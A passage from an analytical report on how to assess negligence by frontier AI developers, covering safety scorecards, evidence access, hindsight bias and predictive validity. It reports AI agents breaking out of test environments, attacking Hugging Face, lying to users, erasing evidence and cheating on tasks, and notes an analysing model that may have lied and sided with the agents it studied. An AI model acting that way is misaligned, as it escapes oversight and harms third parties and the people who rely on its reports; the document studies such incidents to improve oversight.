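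Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, each giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues describe as "substantial agreement". That seems generous, because if each scorer awarded points at about the final average rate, they would agree half the time by chance. Kappa would then be about 0.51, only slightly higher than for the invented assessors.

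The whole team discussed the 117 disagreements and settled on final scores. This is a sensible way to produce a table, but small differences between companies' scores don't mean much. The scorers disagreed on about seven indicators per company, while OpenAI finished just one indicator ahead of Anthropic. The team also sharpened its criteria during scoring, so two new scorers using the finished criteria might agree more often, but this would need to be tested.

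Some of the disagreement came from vague commitments. The companies had promised to protect children, for instance, without saying how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with child-protection groups, while noting that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rule was to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something contradictory. A definition of negligence can't follow that rule, because a company that ran an excellent test and ignored the result would not count as negligent.

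A study can use a stricter scale without testing whether its assessors agree. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist, and scores run from 0% to 100% in seven steps. A firm promise earns a higher score than a phrase such as "may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

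One researcher first scored three of the four parts of the assessment, and a second scored the part on governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team continued until few disagreements remained. Reviewers who can see a colleague's score tend to give similar ones, so this process yields no figure comparable to kappa. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people might score some passages differently. They published their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so someone else could score the same material independently and measure agreement.

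They also calculated that a company matching the best performance on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This score measures the standard of competitors' demonstrated practice, and it suggests that most companies could promise much more without inventing anything. The results section still gives an older figure of 51%. The four parts of the assessment count equally, and the two totals differ only because the best combined score for risk analysis is 39% in the summary and 28% in the results. OpenAI by itself scored 28% on that part, so the lower figure would be right only if no other company had beaten OpenAI on any criterion in that part.

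Wang and colleagues make a similar error, giving the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% fits the company scores they describe. Neither error changes the conclusions, and readers can find and correct both because the two teams published the scores that make up their totals.

Readers of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) can't check its grades in the same way. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, covered nine companies and 37 indicators in its summer edition. Its staff compiled the evidence, and seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades into numbers up to 4.3 and averaged them, but kept each expert's grades confidential. Anthropic came first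 with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

Without the individual grades, outsiders can't calculate how closely the experts agreed. An average of 2.0 could come from seven experts who all gave a C, or from a panel split between A's and F's. This matters most when companies' scores are close. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.88 and 0.87. If four experts graded one of the six areas and one of them had given Alibaba Cloud a grade one step higher, such as a D+ instead of a D, its overall score would have risen by about 0.0125, enough to put it ahead of Z.ai.

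Experts may grade more frankly when their grades are confidential, because companies can't see who failed them. The Future of Life Institute could keep most of that benefit by publishing the grades without the experts' names. Researchers could then measure agreement with a version of kappa that treats a B and a C as closer than a B and an F. Letting experts choose their own weights is harder to defend in an assessment of negligence. Two experts who agree on every fact about a company could give it different grades because one cares more about whistleblowers and the other about bug bounties.

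The scorecards don't all rank companies in the same order. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta just above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments. The institute's panel graded Google DeepMind's framework higher, even though the institute took its indicators for that area, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling's team worked. The panel saw newer versions of some frameworks, which may explain part of the difference. Because the two scorecards share evidence, they aren't fully independent where they agree, as on Anthropic's first place.

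### When a company says nothing

All three scorecards covered companies that disclosed very little, which made it hard to tell a missing precaution from an unpublished one. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on any indicator where it disclosed nothing. Another option is to leave those indicators out. Three invented companies, each assessed on ten indicators, show how much the choice can matter.

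| Company | Met | Shown not to be met | No evidence | Score if silence counts as zero | Score if silence is left out | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan | 7 | 3 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Larch | 6 | 1 | 3 | 60% | 86% | 60–90% |
| Hazel | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 100% | 50–100% |

Rowan comes last if the score leaves out indicators a company doesn't report on, and first if it counts them as zero. Leaving them out rewards Hazel for publishing only good news, and Rowan could improve its score most quickly by no longer reporting its failures. Counting them as zero gives companies a reason to disclose, but it treats Hazel as having failed five indicators when nobody knows whether it did.

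The same choice affects real companies' scores. In the White House study, Microsoft met 22 of the 30 indicators and Meta met 20. Microsoft got two of the three points for protecting model weights, while Meta got none. If those three indicators were left out for every company, Microsoft and Meta would tie at 20 out of 27, and Meta would move ahead of Amazon, with which it had tied. One argument for leaving them out is that companies have good security reasons not to describe their defences. Meta was also publishing the weights of its main models at the time, so the commitment to protect unreleased weights mattered less for it.

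A coding sheet should have a "not applicable" box for indicators that don't apply to a company, and the assessor should remove those indicators from the company's total. Wang and colleagues instead gave many companies credit for marking AI-generated images and audio when they made no models that produce either. Four indicators covered this marking, so a company could earn four points without having such a model. Apple did have one, scored zero on all four indicators, and earned only four points in the entire assessment.

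Not answering an assessor's survey can lower a company's score twice, once for the missing response and again for the missing evidence. The Future of Life Institute sent companies a survey of 35 questions, and answering it was one of the 37 indicators. The five companies that answered, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai, took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer surveys, but the answers also gave the experts evidence that they lacked for the other four companies. Z.ai scored only a hundredth of a point more than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer.

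The experts interpreted a lack of evidence differently. On how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. The absence of reports is very weak evidence of good treatment unless staff can safely speak to journalists.

The assessor should ask the company before coding anything for a verdict of negligence. If the company doesn't answer, the assessor should code the underlying question "not determinable" and record the refusal as a separate indicator, as with missing test logs. A published ranking should show each company's possible range. The ranges of the three invented companies all overlap, so the evidence doesn't support ranking them.

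### Getting better evidence

Better access would shrink those ranges. Five main sources differ in what they can reveal and in who decides what the assessor sees.

| Source | What it can reveal | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Promises, reported tests, release dates | The company | Outsiders can't check the claims |
| Surveys | Internal policies that the company hasn't published | The company | Companies can decline or answer vaguely |
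| Audits | Test logs, security records, approvals | The auditor, within the agreed scope | The company may choose or pay the auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Decisions as staff make them | Set by the agreement | Evaluators may come to depend on the company's goodwill |
| Court disclosure | Messages, objections, drafts | A judge | Slow, and only available for disputes that reach court |

Public documents are the easiest to collect for every release, so they suit the first round of coding, but they are unreliable evidence of conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. An assessor who had read only the framework would have given xAI credit for a report it had not published.

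An audit could check the dates that most of the definitions depend on, such as when staff ran a test, and which version they tested. Outsiders still rarely do this. The Future of Life Institute reports that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that developers often pay the outside testers they use. Illinois's SB 315 is due to introduce audits from 2028. A public registry, as in California, could help people check who the auditors are, but an assessor would also need to know which records each auditor had seen, because an auditor who checks only that a company has a testing policy can't tell whether it finished the tests.

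Companies have already shown outside reviewers some private evidence without being legally required to. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where this private evidence had affected its conclusions, which helps readers who can't see the evidence.

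In a wider exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. Each company could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the report. These terms protect trade secrets and leave the conclusions to the reviewer. A report could still mislead if a company withheld the one fact that explained a bad conclusion. The reviewer should therefore at least be able to say that something important is missing.

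Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company over a long period, could see an objection on the day a reviewer makes it, before anyone knows how the launch will turn out. This makes them especially useful for judging haste and ignored warnings. OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research and three other organisations are a step towards embedded evaluation. But an evaluator who spends a year with the same engineers may become reluctant to call them careless. A company could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators, and neither of the two assessors coding a release should have worked on it.

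Courts can force a company to produce records it would not volunteer, such as the safety team's messages in the Raine case. But lawsuits concern releases that allegedly hurt someone, so a researcher who relied on court records would again be studying the notorious cases. Judges may also keep documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before the public sees them. The prospect of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason not to create such records.

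### The terms of the outside investigation at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much depends on the terms of access, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

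OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators could examine what the agents did, how they cooperated, their reasoning and whether they hid their actions. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how the behaviour arose in training, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were.

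Those exclusions cover most of what an assessor of negligence needs. Agents first reached the internet on 26 May, before the permitted dates, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July, after those dates. An assessor who had only METR's report would therefore have to code most of the containment indicators as "not determinable". The case for calling the July restart careless rests largely on OpenAI's own chronology, which OpenAI published on the same day as METR's report. METR had not seen the chronology beforehand or agreed to check its claims.

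The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their data. They couldn't search its systems directly or question the research model responsible for about 95% of the activity, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 records from a broader search. METR says the later visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, readers would have had a less accurate account, possibly without knowing it.

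There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of the model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied. Assessors who use AI to read long test logs should have a person check a random sample of its findings, and shouldn't use the model under investigation if they have any alternative.

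OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR says that, apart from the places it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. That assurance is valuable, but METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It says this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

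On the forum LessWrong, a commenter responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require it for severe incidents. The criticism is fair as far as negligence is concerned. But OpenAI gave outside investigators access within weeks, while its own inquiry was still running, and provided more data when they asked for it. A developer that refused access would not have faced these complaints about its terms.

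According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should also examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts first.

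Asking OpenAI to volunteer the underlying records achieved little. In letters published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI on 10 August to release its logs of the incident publicly and answer questions by 24 August. OpenAI replied on 31 August. In a second letter, the representative called the response insufficient and complained that OpenAI hadn't released the logs. OpenAI had pointed to its own publications and to the investigation by METR and Redwood, whose terms excluded the questions about OpenAI's safeguards.

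OpenAI had a legitimate reason not to publish everything, since raw logs of a successful attack could contain passwords and instructions for repeating it. An investigator could read the logs privately. To judge whether the company was negligent, the investigator would need to choose which dates to examine, see the records of what staff knew and decided, and report any disagreement over redactions. The company could still remove passwords and technical details that would help an attacker, but not the date someone first raised the alarm.

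## Checking that the definition identifies real carelessness

Assessors can agree perfectly while using a definition that doesn't identify carelessness. If two assessors call a release careless whenever its system card runs to fewer than 20 pages, their kappa will be 1, but they will have measured only the length of documents. To find out whether a definition identifies carelessness, researchers have to compare the assessors' verdicts with something other than a second assessor's opinion.

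The table lists four ways to do this. Its percentages are judgment calls, and researchers should set their own before seeing any results.

| Test | What the researchers do | The definition fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases | Apply it to conduct that informed people already classify as careless or careful | Assessors using it flag fewer than 80% of the careless cases or clear fewer than 85% of the careful ones |
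| Prediction | Follow flagged and unflagged releases for a year | Flagged releases lead to no more incidents than unflagged releases of similar models |
| Discrimination | Vary a company's size, openness or fame while keeping its conduct the same | The verdicts change |
| Resistance to gaming | Ask skilled people to disguise careless releases | Assessors clear more than a few of them |

### Known cases

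For the test on known cases, a panel of engineers, former regulators and lawyers could read the full record of 40 releases or industrial decisions and keep those where nearly all of them agree on whether the conduct was careless. Assessors who haven't met the panel would then apply the definition to the same cases. The set has to include careful conduct, because otherwise a definition that classed all conduct as careless would get a perfect score. Careful cases are harder to find, since few people write reports about launches that went well.

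The cases must also be new to whoever wrote the definition. For example, the containment definition above takes its 30-minute limit from a rule that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face attack. A finding that OpenAI handled that attack negligently would therefore be unsurprising under this definition.

The cases a panel agrees on are likely to be easy. A definition might separate a company that tested nothing from one that tested for three months, and still be useless for the invented nine-day test. The estimates will also be imprecise. If assessors flag 16 of 20 careless cases, they have caught 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%.

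A more serious problem is that the panel may call a decision careless because it ended badly.

### The flood experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how much a known outcome changes judgments of negligence. They asked 76 Stanford undergraduates to consider a city that had built a drawbridge. Ice or debris might jam under the bridge in winter and flood the land upstream. Hiring an operator to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million in damage. Under Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the chance of a preventable flood is above 10% a year.

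Each student listened to one of three half-hour recordings, illustrated with slides. In the first, a planning committee was deciding whether to hire the operator. In the second, the city had decided not to hire the operator, a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge in its first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The same six witnesses gave nearly the same evidence in both. The third repeated the trial, but the judge warned that hindsight is always 20/20 and told the students to think of other ways events could have turned out.

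| What the students heard | Students who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
| Planning meeting, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial, after a flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Trial, with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Three-quarters of the students at the planning meeting made a choice that most of the students at the trial called negligent. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The warning made almost no difference.

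The setting may account for part of the gap, because a trial prompts people to look for someone to blame. The students also decided alone, while jurors deliberate together. But Bigus and Georgiou cite other experiments, including one by Hastie and Viscusi in 1998 and one by Strohmaier and colleagues in 2021, in which people who knew of a bad outcome also judged the defendant more negligent.

The experiment doesn't establish which group judged the risk correctly. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate a disaster that hasn't happened yet. But the evidence the students heard gives the planning group some support. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years. If a flood could happen only in such a year, its annual chance was roughly 8% at most. That is close enough to 10% that a careful city could have decided either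 way, yet most students at the trial found the city at fault.

### Removing the outcome

Since warning people about hindsight didn't help, the better remedy is to leave the outcome out of the file, as the coding procedure requires. Courts can hardly do this. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before hearing what it led to, but jurors would still guess that something had gone wrong because the defendant is being sued.

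Researchers can do better by mixing files on releases that led to harm with files on releases that didn't. If a set contains 10 of the first kind and 30 of the second, an assessor can't infer that a release led to harm just because it has a file. After each verdict, the researchers can ask the assessor to guess whether harm followed. If assessors guess correctly much more often than chance, something in the files is revealing the outcome.

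Removing the company's name is not enough to disguise a famous case. Changing the dates and the type of product may help, and so may recruiting assessors from aviation or medicine who don't follow AI news. If an assessor still recognises the case, the researchers should discard that assessor's verdict on it.

The panel that classifies the known cases also needs to work without seeing the outcomes. Otherwise hindsight could bias its classifications, and the researchers could reject a good definition for disagreeing with them. The researchers can also measure this bias by giving a separate group the same files with the outcomes included. If that group calls 50% of the releases careless and the panel calls 30% careless, a newspaper poll taken after an accident probably overstates carelessness by about 20 percentage points.

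To correct a tendency to underestimate disasters that haven't happened, assessors need evidence about how often similar precautions have failed elsewhere. Hiding the outcome from assessors can't correct that tendency.

### How often a flag is right

A definition that just passes the test on known cases can still produce many false accusations. Suppose 20% of releases are careless, and assessors using the definition flag 80% of the careless releases and clear 85% of the careful ones (invented figures). Out of 1,000 releases, they would reach these verdicts:

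| | Actually careless | Actually careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 120 | 280 |
| Cleared | 40 | 680 | 720 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Only 160 of the 280 flagged releases, or 57%, are careless. Careful releases outnumber careless ones four to one, so even a modest rate of error on them produces many false alarms. A regulator who fined companies for every flagged release would issue 120 fines for careful ones. Clearance is more reliable, because only 40 of the 720 cleared releases, or about 6%, are careless.

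The share of flags that are right, 57% here, depends heavily on how common carelessness is. It would be only 22% if 5% of releases were careless, and 84% if half were.

To make flags more trustworthy, researchers should focus on reducing false alarms. If assessors cleared 95% of careful releases instead of 85%, the share of flags that were correct would rise from 57% to 80%. Catching 95% of careless releases instead of 80% would raise it only to 61%. A regulator could also give flagged releases a second assessment based on new evidence, such as internal test logs. If the second assessment had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 88% of the releases flagged twice would be careless, but 72 of the 200 careless releases would not be flagged twice. Rereading the same system card would help much less, because whatever misled one assessor would probably mislead the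 next.

Researchers can also use the error rates to correct an estimate for the whole industry. In the invented case, assessors flag 28% of releases, although only 20% are careless. To recover the true figure, researchers subtract the 15% false-alarm rate from 28%, which leaves 13%. They then divide by 65%, the difference between the share of careless releases that assessors flag (80%) and the false-alarm rate (15%), to get 20%.

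### Nine developers are very few

The most convincing evidence for a definition would be that the developers it flags later have more incidents than the others. But there are so few frontier developers that luck could easily produce this result. Suppose researchers flag three of nine hypothetical developers, and three of the nine have a serious incident in the following year. There are 84 ways to choose three developers from nine, so a random choice would have a 1 in 84 chance of matching all three. A perfect match would therefore be good evidence that the definition works.

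Suppose only two of the three match. There are 18 ways to get exactly two right and one way to get all three, so someone picking at random would do at least this well 19 times out of 84, a probability of about 0.23. A strong result therefore becomes very weak evidence if just one company happens to avoid an accident.

Researchers would have a larger sample if they followed releases instead of developers. If 20% of flagged releases led to an incident and 10% of the others did, they would need about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five developers that each made 40 releases a year would reach 400 in two years, although too few of those might be flagged. Releases from the same company also share managers and security systems, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated releases would.

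### What workplace injuries can teach

Other industries have had many more workplaces to compare. Researchers there often measure safety climate, meaning employees' perceptions of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. *How it safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) reports that several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many such studies, have found that safety climate is a robust predictor of safety outcomes. One of them, *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), found that workers' safety knowledge and motivation had the strongest relationship with safe behaviour, closely followed by safety climate.

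Many of these studies asked employees about safety and counted injuries that had already happened. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separates these studies from those that counted later injuries. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Across 11 samples, the correlation between a group's safety climate and its later injuries was −0.24, so groups with a better climate tended to have fewer injuries. Across 10 samples, the correlation between a group's injuries and its later safety climate was −0.29.

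Injuries therefore predicted a poor climate about as well as a poor climate predicted injuries. Beus and colleagues call the difference very small, but an earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found a larger difference in the opposite direction. Employees apparently revise their opinion of a workplace after someone gets hurt. Staff whom an assessor interviews after an accident may describe the company as careless partly because the accident happened.

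For AI companies, this means only incidents that happen after the assessment can count as successfully predicted. An incident can also make a company look better in a later assessment. For example, OpenAI tightened its monitoring after July 2026, so an assessor who arrived in October would have found a more careful company than the one that had the accident.

A correlation of −0.24 is useful but modest. Suppose half of workplaces have a poor climate and half have a high injury rate. A correlation of that size would mean that 62% of the workplaces with a poor climate have a high injury rate, compared with 38% of the others. Researchers would need more than 130 AI developers to have an 80% chance of detecting such a relationship among them. With nine developers, the correlation would have to be about 0.67 in size to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

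The exact figure probably doesn't transfer to AI. Injuries at work are fairly common and mostly hurt the people who answer the survey, while serious AI incidents are rare and may hurt people outside the company. Even among ordinary workplaces, Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation could range from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the setting. Cause and effect are also uncertain. *Enhancing hospital safety*, a study of safety climate among hospital staff, calls for more research to establish causality definitively.

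Safety climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period, probably because workplaces change. AI companies change quickly too, so assessors should repeat their assessments at least every year. Employees' perception of their managers' commitment to safety was the part of safety climate most consistently linked to later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30. This gives some support for putting substantial weight on how managers respond to objections and warnings.

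### Why careful companies can look the worst

Researchers can test a definition only against incidents they know about, and companies notice only some incidents and decide how many of them to disclose. Suppose Aspen, an invented developer, has 10 escapes in a year, notices nine and publishes all nine, while Yew, another, has 40, notices eight and publishes four. On the public record, Aspen looks more than twice as bad as Yew, although Yew had four times as many escapes. A definition that correctly flagged Yew would therefore appear to be wrong.

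Older industries have this problem even though the law requires them to keep injury records. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees may fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of discipline or losing a bonus.

In AI, the companies with the best safety grades have disclosed many of the known incidents. The Future of Life Institute's summer index, which used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Within four months, both had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. These companies test powerful models for hacking ability, search their records and publish some of what they find, while a company that does none of this may have nothing to disclose. The disclosures therefore don't show that high grades predict break-ins.

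The institute's grades are also poorly suited to testing prediction, because they depend partly on how companies handle major incidents and whether they report serious ones. Researchers who used those grades to predict incidents would partly be checking the grades against themselves. To avoid this problem, the indicators in a definition of negligence can include how a company responded to earlier incidents, but not the incidents researchers want to predict.

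Incidents that victims discover are less affected by this bias, since the developer doesn't control whether anyone hears about them. But they are rarer, and a victim may not know whose model was involved. Hugging Face announced its break-in before it knew that the agents came from OpenAI.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) is the most systematic public collection of incidents. It lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Examples of overreach in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) include breaking out of a test environment and using resources the agent wasn't supposed to have. Deception covers lying to users and erasing evidence.

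METR also sorts the incidents into four levels by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop them, which is more informative than a simple count. Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. A developer that missed such an incident has probably neglected its monitoring, so a missed incident comes closer to a test of the developer's care than the model's misbehaviour alone.

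The collection is still a poor basis for comparing developers, as its sources make clear:

| Source | Incidents | How they reached the list |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations | 18 | METR chose the most interesting cases after a quick review; it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | Anthropic published them |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | OpenAI published them |
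| Companies that took part in METR's assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

If we judged developers only by the 24 public cases, Anthropic would look seven times as bad as OpenAI, and every other developer would have a perfect record. METR warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. Many of the public descriptions are also too brief to grade with confidence. Nobody can calculate incident rates, because the list doesn't include the number of tasks the agents attempted.

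METR also used a Claude Opus 4.7 model to place each incident within its level, and seven of the incidents came from Claude Opus 4.7. This could have biased the scores, so people should grade a random sample of the incidents before anyone relies on small differences in score.

### Standard tests by outsiders

Outsiders could measure outcomes better by giving every developer's new models the same 1,000 tasks, with the same tools and restrictions, and counting how often each model knowingly broke the restrictions. If one model did so in 2% of runs and another in 4%, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The outsiders could also simulate an escape at each company and time the response, as in the drills described earlier. This would measure the company's care more directly than its model's behaviour does.

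A company couldn't improve its result by looking less hard or publishing less. It could still train its models on similar tasks, so the outsiders would need to keep the tasks private and replace them regularly. Some models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

METR's tests of four developers' internal models are a partial precedent. Participation was voluntary, however, and the companies that would do worst have the most reason to decline. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks from developers' internal use of AI. According to The Decoder, METR also wants companies to log incidents systematically. If those logs also recorded the number of runs, researchers could compare the incident rate in ordinary use with the rate in the tests.

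Standard tests would not increase the number of developers, so even if the three flagged companies had the three worst results out of nine, the probability of that by chance would still be 1 in 84. Testing every major release would help more than testing each company once a year.

### Measuring care or something else

A definition can predict incidents without measuring care. Some safety-climate questionnaires include questions about how dangerous the job is. The answers reveal little about the employer's care, since offshore drilling is risky however well a company runs it. Beus and colleagues found that questionnaires with more of these irrelevant questions had a stronger relationship with past injuries. Injuries correlated at −0.47 with employees' ratings of job risk and at −0.29 with safety climate as a whole, though the −0.47 figure comes from only three small samples.

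AI developers with stronger models and more hacking tests have more opportunities for an accident. The number of times a company tests models with their safeguards off might predict break-ins very well. But such testing is good practice when containment is adequate, so using this count as an indicator of negligence would penalize companies for checking their models. Researchers should therefore compare releases of similar models and count incidents per thousand test runs instead of per company.

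Researchers should check separately that assessors do not mistake openness for care. Ten of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index concern information sharing, which is reasonable for an index that aims to encourage it, but a verdict of negligence should depend on what the company did. Researchers can test whether it does by giving assessors pairs of invented files. One file describes a famous company with 5,000 employees and a 200-page system card, and the other describes an unknown company with 100 employees that reports the same tests, dates and decisions in 12 pages. If assessors find only one company negligent, something other than conduct is affecting their verdicts.

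The files should differ in one respect at a time, or the researchers won't know which difference affected the verdict. Company size is the hardest to interpret, because it can legitimately matter when a precaution is expensive. When the researchers vary it, they should choose precautions that both companies could easily afford.

With real releases, the researchers can try to guess each verdict from the company's headcount, the length of its system card and the number of news stories about it. If they can guess nearly all the verdicts, the definition may add very little beyond these three facts. But large companies might really be more careful, so this result would be a reason to look closer. The paired files would give a clearer answer.

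### Resistance to gaming

Once developers know how assessors will judge them, they can improve their indicators instead of reducing the risks. Researchers can look for weaknesses in the definition in advance by hiring former safety staff to invent careless releases designed to pass the assessment. A panel that sees the full facts confirms that each release is careless. Assessors then judge each release using only the file that the invented company would have shown them.

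Such a team would probably be quick to find the weaknesses in the definitions proposed so far. The strict definition of an adequate evaluation lets a company stop testing when more effort no longer raises the score, so a company could give its testers poor tools and stop on the second day, when the score levels off. The definition of a rushed release requires a company to finish every essential test, so a company could comply by labeling very few tests essential. The obvious fix in both cases is to have someone outside the company approve the tools and the list of essential tests.

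It is fairer to publish every indicator and choose at random which releases and records to inspect than to keep some indicators secret. Secrecy would make gaming harder, but developers couldn't know what was required of them, just as drivers couldn't under Montana's speed law.

Researchers should keep checking the definition after they publish it. If companies improve on both the indicators and the standard outside tests, the definition has probably made them more careful. If they improve only on the indicators, they have probably learned to satisfy the assessors.

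### A reactor with a perfect record

Official indicators failed in a well-documented case from the nuclear industry. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse power plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through the six-inch lid, probably over several years, leaving only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold back the reactor's cooling water. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the incident's lessons, reports that a task force found the incident preventable and blamed failures by the plant's owner, the industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

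The NRC introduced a new rating system in April 2000. It used inspection results and indicators that plant owners reported themselves to rate performance as green, white, yellow or red, with green meaning acceptable. Davis-Besse received only green ratings until workers found the cavity, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

The leak was visible in the plant's data. Before mid-1998, the plant had lost at most about 0.06 gallons of cooling water a minute from unidentified leaks. After repairs in 1999, it was still losing between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, roughly three or four times as much. The plant passed because the NRC's limit was one gallon a minute, but an indicator that compared the plant's leak rate with its past rate would have raised an alarm.

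Other signs never affected the ratings. Staff cleaned boric acid from the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. They had seldom needed to before, but the owner came to treat the cleaning as routine maintenance. The plant recorded the reactor lid as cleaned in 2000, although workers hadn't finished cleaning it. GAO found that the NRC's inspections and indicators did not directly assess safety culture, the priority an organisation gives to safety. The NRC later found many signs that the owner had put production first.

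The good ratings also made the problem harder to find, because the NRC looked less closely at plants it considered good performers. AI assessors could make the same mistake if they inspected a company less often after a high grade. Choosing releases at random protects against this.

Davis-Besse is also a warning about relying on embedded evaluators. NRC inspectors based at the plant knew about the leaks, the acid and the rust, but they didn't realise what these signs meant and didn't pass on enough information for a specialist to recognise the danger. An evaluator inside an AI company would need enough expertise to interpret an odd result, or a quick way to reach someone who had it.

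The comparison has limits. Engineers understand how steel corrodes, and the NRC had already warned plants about boric acid, while AI developers may face failures that nobody has seen before. The signs at Davis-Besse also look clearer now than they did in 2000 because of the hindsight bias that Kamin and Rachlinski demonstrated. One plant can show that a set of indicators missed a serious danger, but not how many false alarms a more sensitive set would have produced. To find out, researchers could give assessors anonymized records from Davis-Besse and a dozen similar plants, all ending in 2000, and see whether the assessors picked out Davis-Besse.

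## What carelessness shows about whether AI will be made safe by default

Researchers could use a definition that passed these tests to estimate how often frontier developers are careless. That estimate would help with a wider disagreement about the future of AI, in which optimists expect developers to fix problems properly as they appear and pessimists expect them to hide the symptoms and carry on.

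### Repair or patch

In 2019, the research group AI Impacts interviewed several thinkers about reasons to expect advanced AI to be safe by default (*Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default*, 2020). Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, made the optimistic case in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He predicted that AI would improve gradually, so systems would fail in ways people could survive before any failed in ways that caused extinction. He expected researchers to learn from the early failures instead of fixing the surface problem and redeploying the system.

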